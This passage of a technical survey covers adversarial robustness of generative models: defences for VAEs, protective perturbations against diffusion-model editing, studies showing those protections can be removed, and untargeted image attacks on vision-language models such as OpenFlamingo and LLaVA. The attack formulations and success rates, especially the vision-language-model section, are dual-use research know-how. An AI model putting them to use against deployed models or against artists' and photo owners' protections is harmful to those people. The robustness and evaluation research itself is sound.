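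After the search, the training step adjusts the encoder to bring the two codes closer, using a version of the distance with an added entropy term. The objective has no reconstruction term for the altered image, so the decoder still learns only from real images, and the whole objective remains a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

To test the method, Cemgil and colleagues froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers on its mean codes. They then attacked the classifiers using PGD with 100 steps, 10 random restarts and a budget of 0.1. The table shows percentage accuracy on seven of the 17 CelebA tasks.

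| Task | Standard VAE, no attack | Smooth encoder, no attack | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 97.4 | 86.5 |
| Necklace | 86.2 | 88.0 | 78.9 |
| Straight hair | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 95.7 | 33.0 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 81.1 | 81.6 | 0.7 |
| Lipstick | 79.2 | 80.3 | 0.6 |

Under attack, the standard VAE scored 0% on all 17 tasks, so the smooth encoder did improve robustness. But its best results come from tasks where one answer is much more common than the other. Few of the people in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right nearly every time, and no perturbation could change its answer. A classifier that usually answers "no" is partly protected in the same way. Smiling, gender and lipstick divide the faces much more evenly, and on these tasks almost none of the correct answers stayed correct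 under attack.

Measured accuracy was typically much higher under weaker attacks, such as 50 steps with no restarts. A stronger search during training helped. Neighbours found by PGD worked much better than random ones, which brought only a limited improvement.

The attacks on the smooth encoder also looked different. Perturbations that fooled the standard VAE had no visible structure, but one attack on the smooth encoder, meant to make the classifier detect a moustache, added a visible beard to the face. The reconstruction showed a man with a beard and moustache. This output matched the altered picture, so it is debatable whether the model made a mistake.

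### Consistency without attacks

Searching for a nearby image that the model handles badly is slow when done at every training step. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) used the VAE's own decoder as a faster source of extra images. They noticed that VAEs are inconsistent, meaning that the encoder often doesn't map a decoded image back to the code that produced it. As a result, if a VAE repeatedly encodes and decodes a digit, the image drifts.

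Their model, the AVAE, corrects this during training:

1. Encode a training image to get a code $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into a new picture, treating the decoder as fixed.
3. Encode the new picture to get a second code $z'$.
4. Penalise the distance between the two codes.

Up to a constant, the penalty is

$$\frac{\|z' - \rho z\|_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

where $\rho$ sets how closely the codes must agree. At $\rho = 0.975$, the value used in the main comparison, the squared distance has a weight of about 10. At $\rho = 0.5$ the weight would be only 0.67. A further term rewards the encoder for keeping some noise in the second code. Because $z$ is a random draw from the encoder's distribution, the decoded pictures vary around each training image, and the encoder learns to treat them consistently.

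The table compares the methods on ColorMNIST. Accuracy is the percentage of digits recognised correctly. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1× | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4× | 13.01 |
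| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4× | 11.72 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5× | 15.46 |
| AVAE, applied after ordinary training | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5× | 12.44 |

A smooth encoder trained at a budget of 0.1 has almost no protection at 0.2. The AVAE's accuracy falls more gradually, although it was trained without attacks or a particular budget. The version in the last row starts from a trained VAE and continues training it only on images from its own decoder, so it can make a model more robust even when the original data are no longer available.

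The AVAE's protection was weaker on CelebA's balanced tasks. Under attack at a budget of 0.1, it scored 68.9% for eyeglasses, compared with 33.0% for a smooth encoder trained with 20-step attacks, and took less than a third as long to train. For smiling, it scored only 3.6%, compared with 1.1% for the smooth encoder, and its accuracy without an attack was 8 points lower. Cemgil and colleagues also found slightly worse reconstructions, which they suggest may be due to the extra constraint on the encoder. They offer no formal guarantee of robustness.

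All these scores are based on labels that a classifier predicts from the code, so they don't test the decoder. Cemgil and colleagues argue that VAE decoders are usually smooth already. An output-space attack would test this claim directly.

### Mixup and synthetic images

Khan and Storkey looked for a way to reduce their spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric, without the blurring that comes with a high β. They suspected that attacks push codes into empty regions of the latent space, where the decoder has never had to produce anything sensible. Mixup training fills some of these regions with blends. It takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with codes $z_i$ and $z_j$, and blends both pairs in the same proportion:

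$$x_m = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j, \qquad z_m = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha)z_j$$

With $f$ for the encoder and $g$ for the decoder, training adds the penalty

$$\|z_m - f(x_m)\|_2 + \|g(z_m) - x_m\|_2$$

The first part trains the encoder to map a blended image to the blended code, and the second trains the decoder to turn that code back into the blended image. The proportion $\alpha$ comes from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so in about 41% of the blends, one image makes up at least nine-tenths of the mix.

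On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, mixup lowered the spectral radius, and the sample reconstructions remained recognisable. This evidence is encouraging but limited. As with a higher β, part of the fall could come from a change of scale, because shrinking all the codes reduces both the first part of the penalty and the spectral radius. Khan and Storkey attacked the models along the top eigenvectors, and a search that recomputes the gradient at each step could do more damage.

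Blending also covers only some of the directions an attacker can take. Every blend lies on a straight line between two training images. The outermost pixels of an MNIST image are black in nearly every example, so training on blends does almost nothing to constrain how the encoder responds when an attacker brightens those pixels. Khan and Storkey warn that empty regions may remain, depending on the weight of the penalty and the size of the training set.

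Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting in the VAE's encoder by training on realistic generated images. A VAE's decoder receives fresh random codes throughout training, but its encoder receives the same images repeatedly, and its outputs can become erratic for inputs that lie between those images. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and then trained VAEs only on its samples. Under an untargeted latent-space attack, these VAEs had a smaller robustness gap than VAEs trained on the original images, and did slightly better than VAEs trained on rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed copies.

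About ten times as many generated images as there were in the original training set, or 500,000 for CIFAR-10, were enough to get nearly all the improvement on unseen test images. Producing that many still takes a lot of computation, and the diffusion model can't add information about the data beyond what its own training set contained.

Xiao and colleagues also reduced the robustness gap by widening the latent code from 64 to 640 channels. Willetts and colleagues had found that the size of the code hardly mattered, but they used other datasets and a different measure of success. Unlike a higher β, the wider code and the synthetic images both improved the VAE's objective on test images. Robustness can therefore improve without a loss of quality, at least in a model that was overfitting.

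### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train a model on the attacks it will face. Mądry and colleagues wrote this for classifiers as a minimum over the model's parameters of a maximum over the norm ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Each training step first searches for the perturbation that does the most harm to the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that harm. For a generative model, the inner problem can be the untargeted attack itself:

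$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell_\theta(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \Delta\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the ordinary training loss, $f_\theta$ is the part of the model to protect, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty for instability. Without the ordinary loss, the best solution would be a model that gives the same output for every input.

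The smooth encoders of 2020 already fit this pattern, with the Wasserstein distance as $\Delta$. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) uses the KL divergence instead, and adds this term to the loss of a VAE:

$$\beta_{\text{robust}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x')\big)\Big]$$

The set $A(x)$ contains the allowed altered versions of $x$, and PGD can search it. The method keeps a low weight on the usual KL term, which a β-VAE weights more heavily, because that term can make the code less expressive. Its robustness therefore comes from a different source than the β-VAE's.

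The choice of distance affects what the model learns. With the KL divergence, the encoder can reduce the penalty by adding noise, even if its mean moves just as far. This may help when the decoder draws random codes, but not when a system uses the mean. The encoder can't reduce the Wasserstein distance by adding noise, but it can by shrinking the codes, since halving every number in them halves the distance.

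Adversarial training has been much less common for generative models than for classifiers, partly because researchers expected it to make the output worse. Smooth Robust Latent VAE (SRL-VAE), a method from April 2025, challenges that expectation. It fine-tunes the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, on images perturbed within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it must keep the codes of ordinary images roughly unchanged because the diffusion model was trained on them.

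On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the reconstructions rose from 23.68 to 24.46 decibels, which corresponds to about 16% less squared error. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. A little extra smoothing could explain both changes, since a smoother picture can have a lower squared error and still look less like the original. The loss of quality is small in either case, but these figures don't measure robustness.

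Measuring a fine-tuned encoder's robustness requires attacks computed on that encoder. The tests of SRL-VAE included protective perturbations, which people add to their own pictures to stop others from editing them with AI. A perturbation computed on the original Stable Diffusion encoder is only a transferred attack when used on the fine-tuned one. Transferred attacks can make a model look much safer than it is, as they did with the hardened classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

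An adaptive attack on SRL-VAE would compute its gradients through the new encoder, use more steps and restarts than the search used in training, and try several objectives. Training against a latent-space attack makes the encoder resist perturbations that move the code furthest, but a smaller shift in another direction may do more damage once the decoder magnifies it.

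## How does the formulation apply to image translation and diffusion models?

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input. Other image models edit their input, for example by adding a smile to a photograph, or learn from a few paintings how to make new ones in the same style. The untargeted attack also applies to these models once the attacker chooses a quantity to maximise, which depends on what the model computes. The motive is often different too, since many people who perturb images in this field want to stop others from editing their photographs or imitating their art.

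### Translating one picture into another

An image translation network takes a picture and returns an altered version of it, such as the same face with blond hair. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, attacked several of these networks to spoil deepfakes, which are faked pictures of real people. Their objective was

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(G(x+\delta),\, r\big)$$

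where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ is the budget, $G$ is the translator, $L$ is a distance between images and $r$ is a reference picture. Setting $r = G(x)$, the translation of the clean photograph, gives the usual untargeted attack.

They counted a translation as disrupted when the average squared change per pixel reached 0.05, where the distortion was very noticeable. Some of their average absolute changes exceed 1, so the pixel values presumably ran from −1 to 1. On that scale, their usual budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 6 levels out of 255, and the threshold is a typical change of about 29 levels. The table gives the share of translations disrupted.

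| Network | Task | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Changing hair colour, gender or age | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation | Changing facial expressions | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation, budget 0.1 | Changing facial expressions | 1.5% | 93.9% |
| pix2pixHD | Turning label maps into street scenes | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN | Turning zebras into horses | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN | Turning photographs into Monet paintings | 22% | 100% |

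Testing only the one-step attack would have made CycleGAN look far more robust than it is. GANimation was the most resistant. It predicts a mask marking which parts of the face to replace and copies the rest from the input, which may limit the damage.

As written, the one-step attack and its 20-step version both start from the clean photograph. When $r = G(x)$, the gradient at that point is zero, as it is for an autoencoder, so in practice the attacks must have started slightly away from the clean photograph.

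Ruiz and colleagues also compared different references on StarGAN. Pushing the output away from the clean translation produced an average squared change of 1.57 per pixel, and pushing it away from the input photograph produced 1.44. Steering the output towards a chosen picture changed it much less, by 0.69 for a white image, 0.53 for random noise and 0.34 for a black image. In a separate test with 10 steps, they adapted the latent-space attack of Kos and colleagues to each of the network's internal layers. Attacking the best layer produced a change of 0.82, compared with 1.37 for attacking the output.

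A person who wants to protect a photograph rarely knows which edit someone will request. StarGAN and GANimation take a second input, $c$, that specifies the change, and a perturbation that ruins one edit may leave another intact. Ruiz and colleagues therefore looked for a perturbation that does damage across all the edits:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_c L\big(G(x+\delta, c),\, G(x, c)\big)$$

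On GANimation, computing the whole sum over all the edits at every step disrupted 53.8% of translations. Cycling through the edits, one per step, takes less computation and disrupted 75.6%. A perturbation computed for the wrong edit disrupted 45.7%.

Oddly, a perturbation computed for the right edit disrupted only 68.7%, and it did slightly less damage on average than cycling. The search for that perturbation must have stopped short of the most damaging one, as with the output-space attack that GRILL beat on TC-VAE. Switching edits at each step may have helped the cycling search escape poor local maxima.

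They also tried to make StarGAN itself robust. StarGAN's translator trains alongside a discriminator $D$, like the decoder of a VAE-GAN. Ruiz and colleagues perturbed the inputs of both networks during training:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x+\delta_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(x+\delta_2, c) + \delta_3)\big)\big]$$

The discriminator is trained to increase this quantity and the translator is trained to reduce it. Under a 10-step attack, the share of disrupted translations fell from 100% to 87.6%, while the average squared change fell from 0.98 to 0.14. The share fell less because the remaining change was usually still above the threshold for disruption. Both figures compare the network's output under attack with its own clean output, so they don't measure whether its edits became worse.

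### Lowering a likelihood

A flow-based model turns a random code into an image through a chain of invertible steps. The code has as many numbers as the image, and running the steps backwards recovers it exactly. Attacking the reconstruction is therefore pointless, since it changes by exactly the perturbation. But a flow model can also compute the likelihood of any image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right|$$

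Here $z$ is the code, $p_z$ is the distribution of codes, and the determinant measures how much the model stretches the space around $z$. One use for such a likelihood is to flag unusual medical scans.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, looked for the perturbation that lowers the likelihood most:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \log p(x+\delta)$$

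The output is a single number, and lower is worse, so the attack needs no reference output. The gradient of this number at the clean image is usually nonzero, so the attack can start from that image.

The problem has an exact solution for a linear model, where the images follow a Gaussian distribution, and an ℓ2 budget $\varepsilon$. If the image is at the mean, the worst perturbation points in the direction in which the data have the smallest variance, $\lambda_{\min}$, and lowers the log-likelihood by $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$. For example, if the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a perturbation of length 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.00125 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second.

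Pope and colleagues then attacked GLOW, a deep flow model trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension for attack budgets of up to 8 levels out of 255. Lower values mean higher likelihood, and each extra bit per dimension divides the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image by $2^{3072}$.

| Training | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
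| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Adversarial training used only perturbed images, which made the model worse on clean ones. The hybrid version mixed clean and perturbed images in equal numbers and avoided most of that decline.

The hybrid model was trained against 10-step attacks, and longer attacks might do more damage. On RealNVP, another flow model, an attack with a budget of 8 raised the score for CelebA faces from 2.9 to 14.3 after 10 steps and to 24.9 after 50, so the search was still improving after 10 steps.

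Pope and colleagues also reversed the attack, perturbing images of random noise to raise their likelihood under the model. On GLOW, one of these images scored 4.2, close to the score of an ordinary photograph. Like the Type I attack, this exploits a model's failure to respond to something that should affect its output.

### Raising the denoising loss

Diffusion models learn by removing noise. During training, a clean image $x$ is mixed with random noise $\xi$:

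$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\xi$$

The time step $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in $x_t$. At early steps $a_t$ is close to 1 and the image is almost clean, while at late steps $a_t$ is close to 0 and $x_t$ is almost all noise. The network predicts the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and the training loss is the squared error of this prediction.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to make an artwork as unlikely as possible under such a model, much as Pope and colleagues had done with flows. The exact likelihood of an image is impractical to compute, because it requires an integral over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to it. Their method, AdvDM, raises the training loss instead:

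$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\xi}\Big[\big\|\xi - \hat{\xi}_\theta\big(\sqrt{a_t}(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\xi,\; t\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $\hat{\xi}_\theta$ is the network's prediction. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder first turns $x+\delta$ into a code, and the noise is added to that. The loss comes from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity below it rises as well, so the evidence that AdvDM works has to come from experiments.

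The objective takes an expectation over noise draws and time steps because a single pair tests the network on only one denoising problem. The person who later uses the picture will draw different noise and may start from a different time step. Suppose three draws are equally likely. One perturbation raises the loss by 9 on the first draw and by nothing on the others, an average of 3. Another raises it by 4 on all three. A search that used only the first draw would choose the first perturbation, although the second does more damage on average and works on all three draws. The sum over edits in the image translation work serves the same purpose, since it also covers choices that the protector can't foresee.

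AdvDM estimates the expectation by sampling. At each iteration it draws new noise and a new time step, computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign. This only approximates gradient ascent on the average loss, because the sign discards the gradient's size. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in nine draws out of ten and −10 in the tenth, the average is negative, but most iterations raise the pixel's value.

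Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM against textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for a subject or style from a few pictures so that people can use it in prompts. The table shows results for 100 photographs of aeroplanes. A higher FID between the generated pictures and the photographs means better protection. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the photographs.

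| Budget, in levels out of 255 | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

With a budget of 8, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 increased the FID from 122.9 to 186.1. With 1,000 steps the FID reached 211.9, but each image took 167 seconds instead of 6. Liang and colleagues attribute the increase to a more accurate estimate of the expectation. But each extra sample also adds a step to the search, so the longer search could explain some of the increase.

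### When the model learns from the perturbed pictures

Textual inversion leaves the diffusion model itself unchanged. DreamBooth, a widely used method for making new pictures of a particular person, retrains the model on a few photographs. The protector then has to attack a model that doesn't exist yet and that will depend on the perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\theta^*\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i)$$

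Here $D$ measures how badly the retrained model reproduces the person, and $L$ is DreamBooth's training loss on each perturbed photograph.

Anti-DreamBooth, a protection tool from 2023, approximates this by alternating between the two problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, describe one round as follows:

1. Copy the current model and train the copy on clean photographs of the person.
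2. Perturb the photographs to raise the copy's denoising loss.
3. Train the current model on the perturbed photographs, then start again.

A later tool, SimAC, keeps this procedure but searches for the time steps at which a perturbation works best, instead of choosing them at random.

### PhotoGuard's targets

Other protective perturbations steer the model towards a chosen result. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which has two versions:

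$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

The first attack makes the encoder $E$ produce the code of some other image, such as a plain grey one. The second makes the whole editing process $f$ return the grey image. Both are targeted attacks, even though the photograph's owner only wants the edit to be unusable and doesn't need it to be grey. In the tests on StarGAN, targets of this kind did much less damage than the untargeted objective, but that result may not hold for diffusion models.

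When Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture, the encoder version of the attack left visible flaws in the image, but the men still wore wedding suits. With the second version, the suits disappeared as well. That version has to send gradients back through many denoising steps. This needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor had, so the researchers used only a few of the steps.

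They protected photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and compared 60 edits of them with the same edits of the originals. The average structural similarity was 0.58 for the encoder version and 0.50 for the full version. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, so part of the difference doesn't depend on a chosen perturbation. For each edit, they looked for a random seed that gave a realistic result on the clean photograph, then reused it on the protected one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it tests each edit with only one seed.

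### The reversal of roles

In most research on adversarial examples, the person who perturbs the input is the attacker, and the goal is a robust model. But protective perturbations are often added by artists or the subjects of photographs, and a robust model defeats that protection. The adversarial training of StarGAN, for example, would help people who make deepfakes. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents resistance to PhotoGuard and similar protective tools as a strength of its SRL-VAE encoder.

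The order of events changes as well. A white-box attacker studies a fixed model and then chooses a perturbation. An artist has to publish the perturbation first, and someone else can then choose the model and process the picture beforehand. If $M$ is the set of everything that person might do, and $D_m$ is the damage to the result of choice $m$, the artist's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{m \in M} \; D_m(x+\delta)$$

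AdvDM and PhotoGuard make $D_m$ large for one known model, which gives little information about its minimum across models. The burden of proof also moves to the protector. An attacker needs only one successful perturbation to show that a model is vulnerable, whereas a protector's claim that a picture is protected fails if a single imitation succeeds.

### How well does the protection last?

The developers of these tools recognised the problem early. Salman and colleagues warned that their perturbations might not survive changes to the picture or work on future models. Liang and colleagues reported that several standard countermeasures only partly undid AdvDM's effect. Within months, though, Liang and Wu (2023) wrote in *Mist* that existing perturbations were weak when the imitation method changed or someone tried to clean the picture, and they combined several loss terms to make a sturdier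 version.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and Glaze, a popular tool for protecting artistic styles. Glaze and Mist steer the encoder towards another style, while Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoising error without a target. The researchers imitated five historical and five contemporary artists, using 18 protected images of each artist's work. People then compared the results with imitations made from unprotected art. They would prefer the imitations made from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

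With the best of several simple methods, the median preference was above 40% for each of the three tools. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so the method didn't depend on the model already knowing an artist's work. Even when the researchers didn't try to get around Glaze, people preferred 30% of the imitations from protected art, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute this gap to small differences in how the two teams trained the imitating model. The tools protected some artists much better than others, but gave artists no way to find out how well they were protected. The judges were paid online workers, who may miss flaws that an artist would see, though many art buyers may miss them too.

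Four tools that protect faces did no better when Chen and colleagues tried to remove the tools' perturbations. The table shows the share of generated portraits of one person that had no detectable face, based on 30 pictures per test. Without protection, the share was 13%.

| Tool | With protection | After attempts to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90% | 20% to 30% |
| SimAC | 100% | 13% to 30% |
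| DisDiff | 87% | 13% to 23% |
| HF-ADB | 13% | 10% to 26% |

HF-ADB concentrates its perturbation in fine detail to make it harder to remove. The perturbation tended to persist, but it offered little protection even before anyone tried to remove it. Chen and colleagues also found that the perturbations from these tools were often visible as stripes, ripples or semi-transparent patterns. The figures come from one person's photographs, although the researchers say others showed the same trend.

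*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six protections against image editing, including PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist, on 2,100 tasks. Perturbations designed for one model worked poorly against models with a different architecture. Removing the perturbations brought the edits 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of clean images, reducing the squared error by between a half and three quarters. The loss of protection is permanent, because anyone with a cleaned copy can edit it as often as they like.

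Protection holds up better against ordinary editing than against deliberate attempts to defeat it. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested how protected pictures fare when people compress, crop and edit them. They measured how closely an edited picture still resembled the original person, artwork or scene, so a lower score means the perturbation disrupted the edit more. After one edit with a model that follows written instructions, unprotected pictures scored 0.73 on average. PhotoGuard lowered this to 0.45, Mist to 0.47 and AdvDM to 0.27. After sequences of up to four operations, protected pictures still scored lower than unprotected ones put through the same sequence.

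Tang and Bharati's separate test of compression, blurring and cropping is less informative because no model edited the pictures afterwards. The scores hardly changed, which shows only that the perturbation leaves a lasting trace. They also report a "survival ratio", the similarity after editing divided by the similarity before it. For perturbations, this ratio falls when the protection does more damage to the edit, so a falling curve doesn't mean that the protection is weakening.

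### The defenders' replies

The Glaze team had criticised an earlier attempt to defeat its tool for relying on automatic scores and for working poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues addressed both criticisms by using human judges and a mix of artists. They also shared their results with the Glaze team before publication, and the team released version 2.1 to resist those specific methods. The update helps artists with new work, but pictures already published keep the old protection, and someone may find a way around the new version.

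Other researchers have looked for sturdier perturbations, as in *BlurGuard* (2025). Its discussion of limitations points out that once an unprotected copy of a picture is public, anyone can edit that copy instead, which no perturbation can prevent. The paper suggests future work on safeguards in the editing systems themselves, such as blocking unverified users, and says that manual editing calls for governance as well as technical defences.

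*MIRAGE* (2026) attacks a different part of the system. Commercial image editors often check a picture before editing it and refuse if it appears to break their rules. MIRAGE perturbs a harmless photograph so that this check rejects it, whatever edit the user requests. Here $f$ is a classifier and the protector chooses its output, so this is a targeted attack of the original kind. It succeeded more than 88% of the time on several commercial editors. However, the protector must still perturb the photograph before posting it, and a company can retrain its classifier afterwards. The method also has no effect on editors without such a check.

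Salman and colleagues proposed that developers of diffusion models offer a service that perturbs people's pictures, and then train their future models to respond to the same perturbations. A picture protected today would then stay protected against the developer's next model. This depends on the developers' cooperation, and it can't bind someone who runs a different model or retrains an open one.

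## Does the formulation carry over to models that answer in text?

A vision-language model takes an image and an instruction, such as a question about the image, and answers in text. An attacker can still perturb the image within a norm ball, so only the measure of output change has to be different. When the input is text, the ball needs a replacement too. (Attacks that seek a particular forbidden answer are targeted and have a different objective.)

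Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A projection layer converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer one token at a time. Many open models use the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

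Words are discrete, but the language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token before it picks one. Logits vary smoothly with the image, so an attacker can follow their gradient. The answer, however, changes in jumps. Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and the top two score 5 and 2. An attack that shifts them to 4 and 3 does not change the answer. If they had scored 5.0 and 4.9, a far smaller shift would have changed which token was picked, and might have changed later ones too.

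### Degrading captions

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters. For an image $x$, an instruction $t$ and a correct caption with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, t,\, x+\delta)$$

The sum grows as the model gives the correct caption less probability. That caption comes from the dataset, whereas the general form of Kuzina and colleagues uses the model's own output on the clean image as the reference. This makes the attack more like one on a classifier. The sum's gradient at the clean image is usually nonzero, and a model that gave every picture the same useless caption would score badly instead of counting as perfectly robust.

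The table shows the results after 500 steps. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. Its minimum is 0, and good models can score above 100. The last two rows give the percentage accuracy of answers to questions about images.

| Dataset | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
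| OK-VQA (accuracy) | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz (accuracy) | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

At the larger budget, 4/255, the model did worse than human captions shuffled at random among the COCO pictures, which score about 3. One of its captions only repeated "spider web". At the smaller budget, which changes each colour value by at most one level, the model described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

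The untargeted attack also needed fewer steps than a targeted one. In a test on 100 images with a budget of 1/255, ten steps of the untargeted attack reduced the CIDEr score to 38.57, while no targeted attack had produced its chosen caption after ten steps. After 5,000 steps, the score was 7.49 and 83% of the targeted attacks had succeeded. The score was still falling, so the 500-step results in the table probably understate the possible damage.

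The objective lowers the probability of only one correct caption. If that caption is "a dog on a beach", the search can make progress by pushing the model towards "a puppy by the sea", which is also correct. Later tests therefore use several correct captions for each image.

### Attacking only the image encoder

Sending gradients back through the whole language model is slow, so *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs an untargeted latent-space attack on the image encoder alone. It minimises the cosine similarity between the codes of the clean and perturbed images. With a budget of 4/255, the attack cut the average CIDEr score of three models on COCO from 104.8 to 5.8.

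The result depended heavily on which code they attacked and how they measured the change. CLIP's encoder outputs one vector for each patch of the image, plus a class token, which is a single vector that summarises the whole image. The table gives COCO scores for LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model that scores 115.5 without an attack.

| Code attacked | Distance | CIDEr under attack |
|---|---|---|
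| Class token | Cosine | 25.5 |
| Patch vectors | Euclidean | 39.6 |
| Patch vectors | KL divergence | 34.3 |
| Patch vectors | Cosine | 7.1 |

LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors but not the class token, so an attack on the class token affects the answer only indirectly. Mei and colleagues suggest that a search based on Euclidean distance may concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the projection layer barely responds to. The latent-space attack in the earlier linear example failed similarly, when the decoder shrank the change that the encoder had magnified.

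They also proved that if the projection layer is linear and its smallest singular value is above zero, any change in the patch vectors changes the language model's input, but the model may still give the same answer.

An attack through the whole model still did more damage than the encoder attack at the same budget. It reduced LLaVA's COCO score to 3.1 and its accuracy on questions about text in images to 0%, while the encoder attack reduced them to 7.1 and 10.1%. But attacking all the COCO test images through the whole model would take an estimated 41.9 hours, compared with 8.5 for the encoder attack.

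*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports encoder attacks on four more open models. The attacks used squared Euclidean distance and started from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the gradient is zero at the clean image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255.

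| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Granite-Vision | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

Phi-3.5-Vision looks highly robust to targeted attacks, but the untargeted attack nearly always worked. The untargeted attack had an easier standard to meet, since it needed only a description with a different main idea, while a targeted attack had to produce a description of another randomly chosen picture. A separate language model judged both. Two accurate descriptions of a busy scene can also differ in their main idea, so a test with random noise of the same size would help to show how many of the untargeted successes come from the attack.

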